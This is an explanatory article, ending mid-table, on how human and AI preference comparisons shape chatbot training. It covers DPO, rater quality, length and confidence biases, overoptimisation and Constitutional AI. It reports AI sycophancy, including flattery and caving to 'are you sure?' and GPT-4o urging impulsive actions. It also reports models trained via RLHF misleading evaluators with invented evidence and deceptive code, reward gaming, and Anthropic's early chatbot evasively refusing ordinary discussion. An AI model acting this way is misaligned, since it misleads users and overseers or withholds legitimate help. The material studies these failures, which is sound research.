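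At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, which corresponds to a 50% chance that a rater prefers B. Suppose β is 0.1, as it was for Llama 3, and training doubles the probability of Response B and halves that of A. The difference between the logarithms is then 1.39. Multiplying it by β gives 0.14, which raises the predicted chance to 53% and lowers the loss to 0.63. For the predicted chance to reach the 69% from the earlier example, the ratio of B's probability to A's would have to grow to about 3,000 times its starting value, just as it would with a reward model and a drift penalty.

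The loss depends only on the gap. If B's probability halves and A's falls to an eighth, the loss is also 0.63, even though the model has become less likely to give the better response. Meta added a second term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely. It also excluded formatting markers that appear in both responses, because the loss would raise and lower their probability at the same time. Leaving them in sometimes seemed to make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly.

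Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Meta used it on a model with 405 billion parameters and found that it needed less computing than reinforcement learning and worked better, especially for following precise instructions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits DPO with making training simpler and more stable.

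However, stale comparisons are a bigger problem with DPO, because it learns only from the pairs it is given, whereas a reward model can score responses the chatbot has just written. This is a good reason to train on the newest batches, as Meta did. Meta still trained a reward model for Llama 3. The chatbot typically wrote 10 to 30 responses to a prompt, and Meta used the reward model to pick the best one as a demonstration.

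### Five requirements in one prompt

Meta told Llama 2's workers to start with fairly simple prompts and make them more complex over time, and it did much the same for Llama 3. One way to make a prompt harder is to add explicit requirements. In *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), these cover length, format, style and content, and should be specific, actionable and free of conflicts. The study gives these rules to an AI model, but they suit human writers too. An example prompt in *EvoLM* (2026) requires a summary in exactly three paragraphs, each with a title in square brackets and the word "innovation" at least twice. The summary must not contain the words "obsolete" and "manual".

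A worker could rewrite the earlier prompt for the tenant's letter with five requirements:

> Write a letter to my landlord about my $1,200 deposit. Use exactly two paragraphs and no more than 60 words. Ask for an itemized list of deductions. Don't mention court. Be polite but firm.

The model produces two letters.

> Response C: I moved out five weeks ago and have not received my $1,200 deposit. Please return it or send me an itemized list of deductions.
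>
> The carpet shows only ordinary wear. I would like to settle this without going to court, so please reply by Friday.

> Response D: I'm so sorry to bother you about my $1,200 deposit. If it isn't too much trouble, could you perhaps send me an itemized list of deductions?
>
> There is no rush at all, and I completely understand if you need to keep the money. Thank you for being such a wonderful landlord!

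| Requirement | How to check it | Response C | Response D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two paragraphs | Count | Met | Met |
| No more than 60 words | Count | Met (45) | Met (51) |
| Asks for an itemized list | Read | Met | Met |
| Doesn't mention court | Search for the word | Not met | Met |
| Polite but firm | Judge the tone | Met | Not met |

Both letters meet four of the five requirements. A hurried rater may miss the mistake in C, because the sentence is about avoiding court, but a program that searches for the word will find it. A simple search can't detect that D nearly gives up the money. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, separates requirements that a program can check from those that need judgment. If a developer trained only on what a program can count or search for, D would win, although most tenants would probably rather send C with a few words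 deleted.

Easy prompts stop being useful for training because the model's responses become equally good. Suppose a model meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others. If a prompt has one requirement, one response passes and the other fails in only 18% of pairs. With five requirements, a response meets all of them 59% of the time, and 48% of pairs differ. Adding too many requirements makes the prompt too hard. With 40, almost every response fails at least one, and only 3% of pairs differ.

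*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) automates this adjustment. An AI model reads two responses to a prompt and adds one requirement only if the chatbot has fully mastered the prompt. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes 1,000 expert-written training prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. Training on them improved results on instruction-following tests designed by other teams.

While preparing programming examples for Llama 3, Meta kept only responses that got full marks for correctness and style from an earlier version of the model. Test results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed many of the difficult prompts. Meta restored the balance between easy and hard prompts by revising responses to the hardest ones until they passed.

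Early versions of Llama 2's chatbot stopped following instructions that were meant to last a whole conversation. When the model was told to play a public figure or have a certain hobby, its replies still reflected the instruction at the second turn, but only 10% of the time at the fourth and never at the sixth. Meta's researchers attached the instruction to every user message while the model generated sample replies, then deleted it from all but the first message and trained the model on the result. Afterwards, its replies reflected the instruction in every test, up to 20 turns.

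### Checking the raters

Candidates for Meta's data work took four tests. A 50-minute exam covered grammar, reading and writing. Another had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In a third, they graded and ranked responses and had to match the preferences of Meta's staff on more than 26 of 31 questions. Finally, they wrote responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts, and Meta's staff graded the responses by hand.

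*The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 people who commissioned data work on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. Many relied on improvised qualification tasks and held untested beliefs about who the workers were and what they could do. The researchers argue that these tasks may measure quality inconsistently or measure something else.

Tasks with known answers can also catch problems later. A developer might slip in a pair of letters, one of which runs to 200 words despite a 60-word limit, and see who prefers the long one. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, recommend that workers pass a set of known-answer tasks before starting and that developers monitor agreement during the work. They say developers commonly hand out a PDF, start production at once and check quality afterwards.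 In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, missing responses or unusual behaviour. Known-answer tasks catch carelessness, but they can't show whether someone judges close calls well, because close calls have no agreed answer.

A second review can cover those. Meta's reviewers approved workers' submissions, fixed small faults themselves, or sent back weak work with an explanation. A written reason makes a reviewer's job easier. If a rater prefers Response A "because it gives a clear deadline", the reviewer knows that the rater believed the false claim. The 16 raters in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had to give the main reason for each choice in one to three sentences. The researchers used these reasons only for checking.

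Researchers disagree about whether reasons are also useful for training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to write a reason before its verdict scored 88.1%, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), when the chatbot writes new responses to a prompt, the scoring system can use what people wrote about earlier responses to that prompt, such as which private details had leaked. This may work better because the reasons concern the same prompt.

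### What 72.6% agreement means

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead, which subtracts chance agreement (50% with two options) and rescales the result so that perfect agreement is 1. For these contractors, kappa is (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.45.

To work out how often each rater is right, assume that every comparison has one right answer and that each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

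> p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

The solution above one half is p = 0.836, so on these assumptions, 72.6% agreement means each rater is right about 84% of the time. Both are wrong on only 2.7% of comparisons, and when they agree, they are right 96% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters would be right about 93% of the time, so adding raters would improve the data.

The same agreement rate can arise when no rater makes a mistake. If 83.6% of people prefer a warm reply and 16.4% a dry one, two raters picked at random will also agree 72.6% of the time. A larger panel would then only make the warm reply more certain to win, and the model would learn to give it to everyone. The rate would also be the same if raters all agreed on 45.2% of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest, but an "accuracy" of 84% would then describe neither set of comparisons. The agreement rate alone doesn't show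 which of these cases applies.

A mostly straight group of raters may judge an anti-gay post harmless although it hurts gay people. Eckman and colleagues use this example to show that the majority can be wrong, and they recommend treating disagreement among raters as information.

Asking the same people again can help separate differences in taste from random error. A rater who firmly prefers dry replies will choose the dry one both times, while a careless rater may not. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68.0% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other at least that often, which suggests that many choices between similar responses don't reflect firm tastes. But only 75 comparisons were repeated, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and these raters were judging how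 a chatbot should use its memory of a user.

Low agreement may also mean that the responses are close in quality. When Meta had three people compare each pair of responses in its final tests, their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the models were similar in quality.

### NVIDIA publishes its comparisons

Model reports give too little detail about human comparisons for these calculations. The Llama 2 report gives the size of every batch and the pass marks for workers, but the Llama 3 report breaks down its comparisons only by percentage, with 82% in general English and the rest in programming, other languages, and reasoning or tool use. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) complain in *HelpSteer2* that most developers disclose few details about their preference data. NVIDIA has published its own HelpSteer datasets, which anyone may use commercially.

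For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 US workers scored two responses to each of 10,681 prompts on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people scored each response, and two more scored it if the helpfulness scores were far apart. Agreement on helpfulness, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, started at 0.47. It rose to 0.71 after NVIDIA clarified the instructions, had every score reviewed at least twice and removed unreliable workers. It reached 0.79 after NVIDIA discarded the responses on which people still disagreed most. In total, NVIDIA removed about half of all the scores.

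HelpSteer2-Preference added comparisons of the same responses, on a scale with no option for a tie. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, this time almost entirely through filtering. NVIDIA kept only the three closest verdicts on each pair, then dropped the pair if those three were still far apart or averaged out to a tie. For example, if four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which are still too far apart, so NVIDIA would drop the pair. The 0.88 therefore measures agreement only among the verdicts that NVIDIA kept. The filtering may also have removed verdicts that reflected a minority's taste.

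The comparisons also showed differences that the scores did not. Raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness score.

Careful selection seems to have helped. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on a standard test. The same starting model scored 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's much larger public dataset and 79.1% when trained on OpenAssistant's. Filtering can't explain the whole difference, because HelpSteer2 also had newer responses and detailed scores, whereas Anthropic's dataset recorded only which response people chose.

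*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people, including specialists, in 77 countries and regions. Specialists who rated science and maths responses needed a relevant degree, those who rated code needed work experience in software, and the other specialists had to be fluent in one of 13 languages. Raters could use a search engine but not a chatbot. The guidelines told them to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so they would have skipped the tenant's original question. Reward models trained on the comparisons scored 82.4% and 73.7% on two harder tests, about ten points above the previous best.

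The paper also describes how other developers used human judgments at the time. Reports on training with automatic checks for maths and code still stressed the need for human feedback on tasks such as writing an engaging story. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had the strongest models but were still hiring specialists. Other teams had AI models make many of the comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), these models followed nearly the same guidelines as the human raters.

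HelpSteer3's raters came from two vendors. Scale AI's raters, who judged the general, science and code responses, mostly called one response clearly better, while Translated's raters, who judged the other languages, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer verdicts, or that the prompts in other languages were easier and produced more similar responses. If the difference came from the vendors, a rule such as Llama 3's, which keeps only clear preferences, would discard more of Translated's judgments than Scale AI's even when the responses differed just as much.

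## 2022 to 2025: what raters' preferences reward besides quality

Comparisons don't record why a response won, so the reward model learns whatever the winners have in common, and some of that has little to do with quality. Winning responses may be slightly longer, sound more certain or agree with the user more often. Reinforcement learning can then increase all of these traits, even though nobody asked for them.

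### A reward for length alone

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer responses. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on three sets of preferences. One came from WebGPT's raters and another from votes on the question site Stack Exchange. In the third, RLCD, a program made the pairs, for example by prompting a model to write an unhelpful response and using it as the rejected response.

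| Preferences | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of the reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

For the third column, the researchers compared the rewards of responses of similar length. For the last column, they dropped the reward model and rewarded responses only for approaching a target length. The win rates measure how often AI judges preferred the trained model to the starting model. The length-only reward did about as well as the one learned from preferences.

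AI judges may favour length themselves, and longer answers can be better because they contain more. But length alone didn't determine the judges' choices. When the researchers took the longest of eight responses from the starting model to each WebGPT question, the win rate was only 48%, although these responses averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the length-trained model. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the length-trained model had to add description to reach its target length. If so, part of the apparent benefit of the preference data was fuller answers, which a reward for length alone could also have produced.

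WebGPT's raters leaned only slightly towards longer responses, choosing the longer one in 55.7% of comparisons. Yet across sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between the reward model's scores and length was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. In most comparisons, the model gave the two responses nearly equal rewards. When the rewards clearly differed, the longer response usually got the higher one, even where the rater had picked the shorter.

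Reinforcement learning can exaggerate this preference further. The earlier formula for the best policy raises the odds of a preference to the power 1/β. If the starting model is equally likely to write either response and only length affects the reward, a β of 0.1 turns odds of 55.7 to 44.3 into about 10 to 1.

One remedy is to balance the comparisons so that longer responses don't win more often than shorter ones. This worked on the Stack Exchange data, where the trained model's responses averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to those of the model trained the usual way 57% of the time. On the WebGPT data, however, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On the RLCD data, rewards still rose with length.

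Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems, then made the correct answers wordier. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several recent models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, chose it less often, so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one. The researchers reduced both biases by finding and deleting a direction in the reward model's internal numbers that separates long answers from short ones.

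Correcting one fault can also introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the researchers penalized length while training a small Llama model. Its responses became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. The researchers argue that a model that can no longer gain reward through length will use whatever else the reward model overvalues. Tests on a fixed set of responses can't detect this, because the new fault appears only in what the model writes after training. None of the 30 published remedies they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule it out. They recommend also measuring confidence and sycophancy in the trained model's own responses.

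### Errors in a confident voice

Raters may favor overconfident responses because certainty is easier to notice than errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another to mark ten kinds of error in the same responses. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and details that contradicted the user's request lowered it much less.

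The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 responses themselves for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive responses. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

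Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation alone doesn't prove that raters were biased, since the confidence of good responses may be justified. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence of bias, though it treats three authors' judgments as the standard. The evidence that training on human feedback makes chatbots more assertive is weaker still. Llama 2's chatbot sounded more assertive than other models whose responses got the same quality scores, but a single model isn't enough to establish that human feedback was the reason.

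Asking raters to score each quality separately doesn't remove the effect of first impressions. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though the prompt doesn't affect whether a statement is true. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable, trained raters would reduce the problem. For factual claims, the fact-checking designs described earlier go further by requiring raters to look at evidence before giving an overall verdict.

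Recent reward models still favour flat statements over hedged ones. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers on four tests. All five reward models rewarded wrong answers more when they were stated flatly than when they were hedged. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Deleting the direction associated with hedging from the models' internal representations helped, as they then favoured flat statements on questions they had originally got right and hedged ones on questions they had got wrong.

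### Agreeing with the user

Suppose the tenant had written, "I know landlords have to return a deposit within 30 days." Response A's error would then confirm the tenant's belief. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means pursuing approval at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, the chatbots often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots often repeated the error, even though they named the right poet when asked directly.

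To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model using these labels predicted raters' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the features with the strongest effect, but truthfulness also helped.

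These results depend on GPT-4's labels, and some unlabelled feature that often accompanies agreement could explain them. In a second, more direct experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive responses that agreed with each one. Claude 2's reward model gave these a higher reward than a bare correction 95% of the time, but the comparison favoured the persuasive response, which the researchers had selected from 4,096 attempts. A correction with a full explanation usually got a higher reward than the persuasive response, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive response still scored higher 45% of the time.

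Crowdworkers also usually chose the full explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and might have done better with a search engine. But they were judging somebody else's mistake, and a user who holds the misconception may find the flattering response harder to resist.

When the researchers used this reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses, the chatbot repeated users' mistakes less often, but during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, it repeated them more often. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition that may explain such mixed results. Sycophancy increases if sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-reward responses. The outcome therefore depends on the starting model and the prompts as well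 as on the raters.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent after the word-guessing stage but present in every version trained further. Some of those later versions were taken after supervised fine-tuning, so raters' comparisons are probably not the only cause. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

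Sharma and colleagues found a simple way to make the reward model select sycophantic responses less often. Before it scored a conversation, they added an exchange in which the user asks for truthful responses and the assistant agrees. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes changing the training objective so that the policy stays as close as possible to the usual result without becoming more sycophantic than the starting model. This would prevent reinforcement learning from adding sycophancy, but it would not remove any that supervised fine-tuning had already introduced.

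Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticize how sycophancy is measured. They found five ways of measuring it in the literature, but no study that tested whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. This matters most for cases like "Are you sure?", where reconsidering can be reasonable, and less for the misconceptions, where the flattering response is false.

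### Did training teach a model to mislead its raters?

If raters can't check an answer, a model might raise its reward by arguing better for wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with people on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They trained the models with rewards meant to resemble human judgment. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average.

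Evaluators then judged responses from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged the story answers had three minutes per answer. They could consult the story, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, too long for most people to read in that time. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

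| Task and reward | Wrong responses judged correct, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's responses after it was trained, but the responses were hardly more accurate. The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. The trained model invented more convincing evidence about the stories, and its faulty programs were harder to read and passed the kinds of tests that people write.

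Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut off the stories so early that 86 to 88% of the questions no longer had a determinable answer, according to GPT-4o. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and after training it chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

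The critics then retrained a model with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story. They also made a few other changes, including using a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, retest the other reward model or rerun the programming training, where about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut off.

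The rates in the table are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary training does. The experiment is still informative about training in which neither the model nor the source of the reward has access to the truth, which can also happen when raters judge subjects they don't understand. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on actual correctness misled evaluators far less. Both results support giving the people or systems that supply the reward enough evidence to recognise a correct answer and enough time to use it.

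### When a higher reward means a worse response

The reward model can also fail to match its raters' judgements. OpenAI's summary project had already found that reward scores could keep rising while raters liked the summaries less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, called overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human verdicts would have cost too much, they replaced the raters with a large reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's comparisons, then optimised responses against the smaller models.

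At first both rewards rose. Then the gold reward peaked and fell, while the smaller model's reward kept rising. Early on, the easiest way to raise the smaller model's reward is to write better responses. Later, more of the increase comes from responses that the smaller model mistakenly scores too highly.

The researchers measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. One method was to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest reward. The gold reward then followed this curve:

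> gold reward = d(a − bd)

Here a is the initial rate of improvement and b determines how quickly the smaller model's errors cancel it. The curve peaks when d is a/2b and returns to zero when d is a/b. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement is gone at four times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(a − b log d), with different values of a and b. That curve falls more slowly after its peak, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

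More comparisons raised the peak and narrowed the gap between the two rewards. The smaller models did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times instead of once made no difference. A stronger drift penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

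Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more comparisons help. Their theory puts a ceiling on the improvement over the starting model:

> improvement ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ measures how much responses vary in quality, and p is the share of responses relevant to any one prompt. If K is the smaller term, the policy can't move far enough to use everything learned from the comparisons. If K is larger, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. A developer with more comparisons can therefore allow more divergence, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

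In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If improvement were exactly proportional to this square root, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would increase it by only 22%. The pattern also held when the researchers randomly reversed about a third of the verdicts. However, a plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model again stood in for people.

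Both studies defined the gold reward as true quality, so more comparisons always brought the smaller model closer to true quality. With human raters, more comparisons only bring the reward model closer to what raters choose, even where they tend to overlook errors.

Quality also peaks and then falls with methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

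### When neither rater is wrong

An agreement rate alone can't separate mistakes from differences in taste, so researchers have looked for other signs. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) also records what raters read, including estimates of which words they looked at. In one example, a rater chose a response about beef patties that described mayonnaise as a weapon, but the rater's gaze had lingered on that phrase, so they evidently hadn't overlooked it. Raters' written reasons can also help. Wang and colleagues searched the reasons in HelpSteer3 for words such as "accurate" to find out which qualities had influenced each choice. But reasons written for the non-English responses averaged only 144 characters, so a missing word doesn't mean the rater ignored that quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checking whether changes in the rater's own state also influence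 their choices.

Researchers need to know who the raters are to learn whether different kinds of people want different things. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries, including samples that match the census in the UK and the US. Their prompts included controversial subjects and questions of value, where disagreement is common. PRISM links every rating to a detailed but pseudonymous profile of the participant, while an ordinary dataset would keep only the winning response.

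Suppose a reward model learns from all the raters' choices together, and the tenant's question has a long, a medium and a short answer. Sixty percent of the raters rank the answers long, medium, short, and the other 40% rank them short, medium, long.

| Comparison | Winner | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Long or medium | Long | 60% |
| Long or short | Long | 60% |
| Medium or short | Medium | 60% |

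The reward model learns the majority's order exactly. The medium answer, which nobody ranked last, comes second. If the starting model is equally likely to give each answer and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the long one about 93% of the time, the medium one 6% and the short one 0.4%. So 40% of people almost never get the answer they wanted. The result would be the same if they cared much more than the majority, because each comparison counts as one vote.

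Hiring a more representative group of raters changes which view has the majority, but the minority's preferences are still overridden. A developer can instead keep the groups' preferences separate or let users choose. In the tenant's case, the model could offer a short answer and expand it on request. These options suit matters of taste, but not factual claims such as the 30-day deadline, which is false regardless of who asks.

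### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects.

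Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differ from hired raters' comparisons. A user usually sees one response, without a blunter alternative beside it, and is the person being flattered. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish user feedback from hired raters' feedback, and accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests showed no serious problem, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

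The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also conceded that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and promised them more control. In its second account, OpenAI said it would also change its release process by testing for sycophancy, giving more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes letting volunteers try an update first. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when trial users preferred the new version.

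## 2022 to 2026: rating work handed to AI models

A developer that changes its mind about what makes a good response has to collect new comparisons, because the old ones still reward the old behaviour. Anthropic had this problem in 2022. Its crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so its chatbot often refused to discuss controversial subjects and, after one objectionable request, could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model make the harmlessness comparisons instead, following a short list of written principles. Anyone can read those principles to see what the model was told to prefer, which nobody could work out by reading tens of thousands of comparisons.

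### Sixteen principles and a model that applies them

The researchers called their list of 16 principles a constitution. Many address harm in general, and others address particular kinds of harm. Under one principle, the model chooses the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

The first stage of training produced demonstrations:

1. The researchers gave a prompt meant to provoke harm to a chatbot trained only to be helpful. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
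2. They told the chatbot to criticise its own reply according to a randomly chosen principle. It answered that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. They told it to rewrite the reply. The new version advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble.
4. They repeated the second and third steps until they had four revisions for each prompt, then fine-tuned a model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful replies.

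Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and a model wrote another 140,335. The chatbot's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten replies were generally less harmful. Large models did almost as well when the researchers skipped the criticism and asked directly for a rewrite.

The second stage produced comparisons. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each of the 182,831 prompts. A feedback model then read the conversation, one random principle and both replies, and answered A or B as in a multiple-choice test. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. If it gave A 70%, the reward model's loss was:

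> loss = −0.7 log P(A preferred) − 0.3 log P(B preferred)

This loss is lowest when the reward model also gives A a 70% chance, which in the Bradley-Terry formula means a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With an ordinary label that records only a winner, widening the gap always lowers the loss. The graded labels worked much better than these ordinary ones. But when the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme replies. The researchers limited those probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target gap to at most 0.41.

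People still judged helpfulness, and the reward model learned from 135,296 of their comparisons as well as the 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness. Reinforcement learning then went ahead as usual.

Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human comparisons for both qualities. It was also almost never evasive. But the test instructions told crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained their objections over evasive ones when both were equally harmless, and the human comparisons used to train the other chatbot predated that instruction. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from better rules for comparing replies, rather than from the AI model being a better judge than people.

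Too much reinforcement learning made the chatbot preachy. Its answer to a question about racial superiority rejected the idea, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve. Rewriting a principle is much easier than hiring people to redo their comparisons, but someone still has to decide what it says. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and wrote that a wider group should redevelop them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object. A constitution applies to every prompt, while a rubric can be specific to one.

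### Human and AI choices on the same pairs

Anthropic had changed both the judge and the rules, so its experiment could not show how an AI judge compares with a human one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They took pairs of responses that people had already compared, from OpenAI's summary project and Anthropic's 2022 dialogues, and trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the choices of PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same smaller model, and people judged the results.

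| Who made the comparisons | Summaries preferred to the starting model's | Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | Replies rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 76% |
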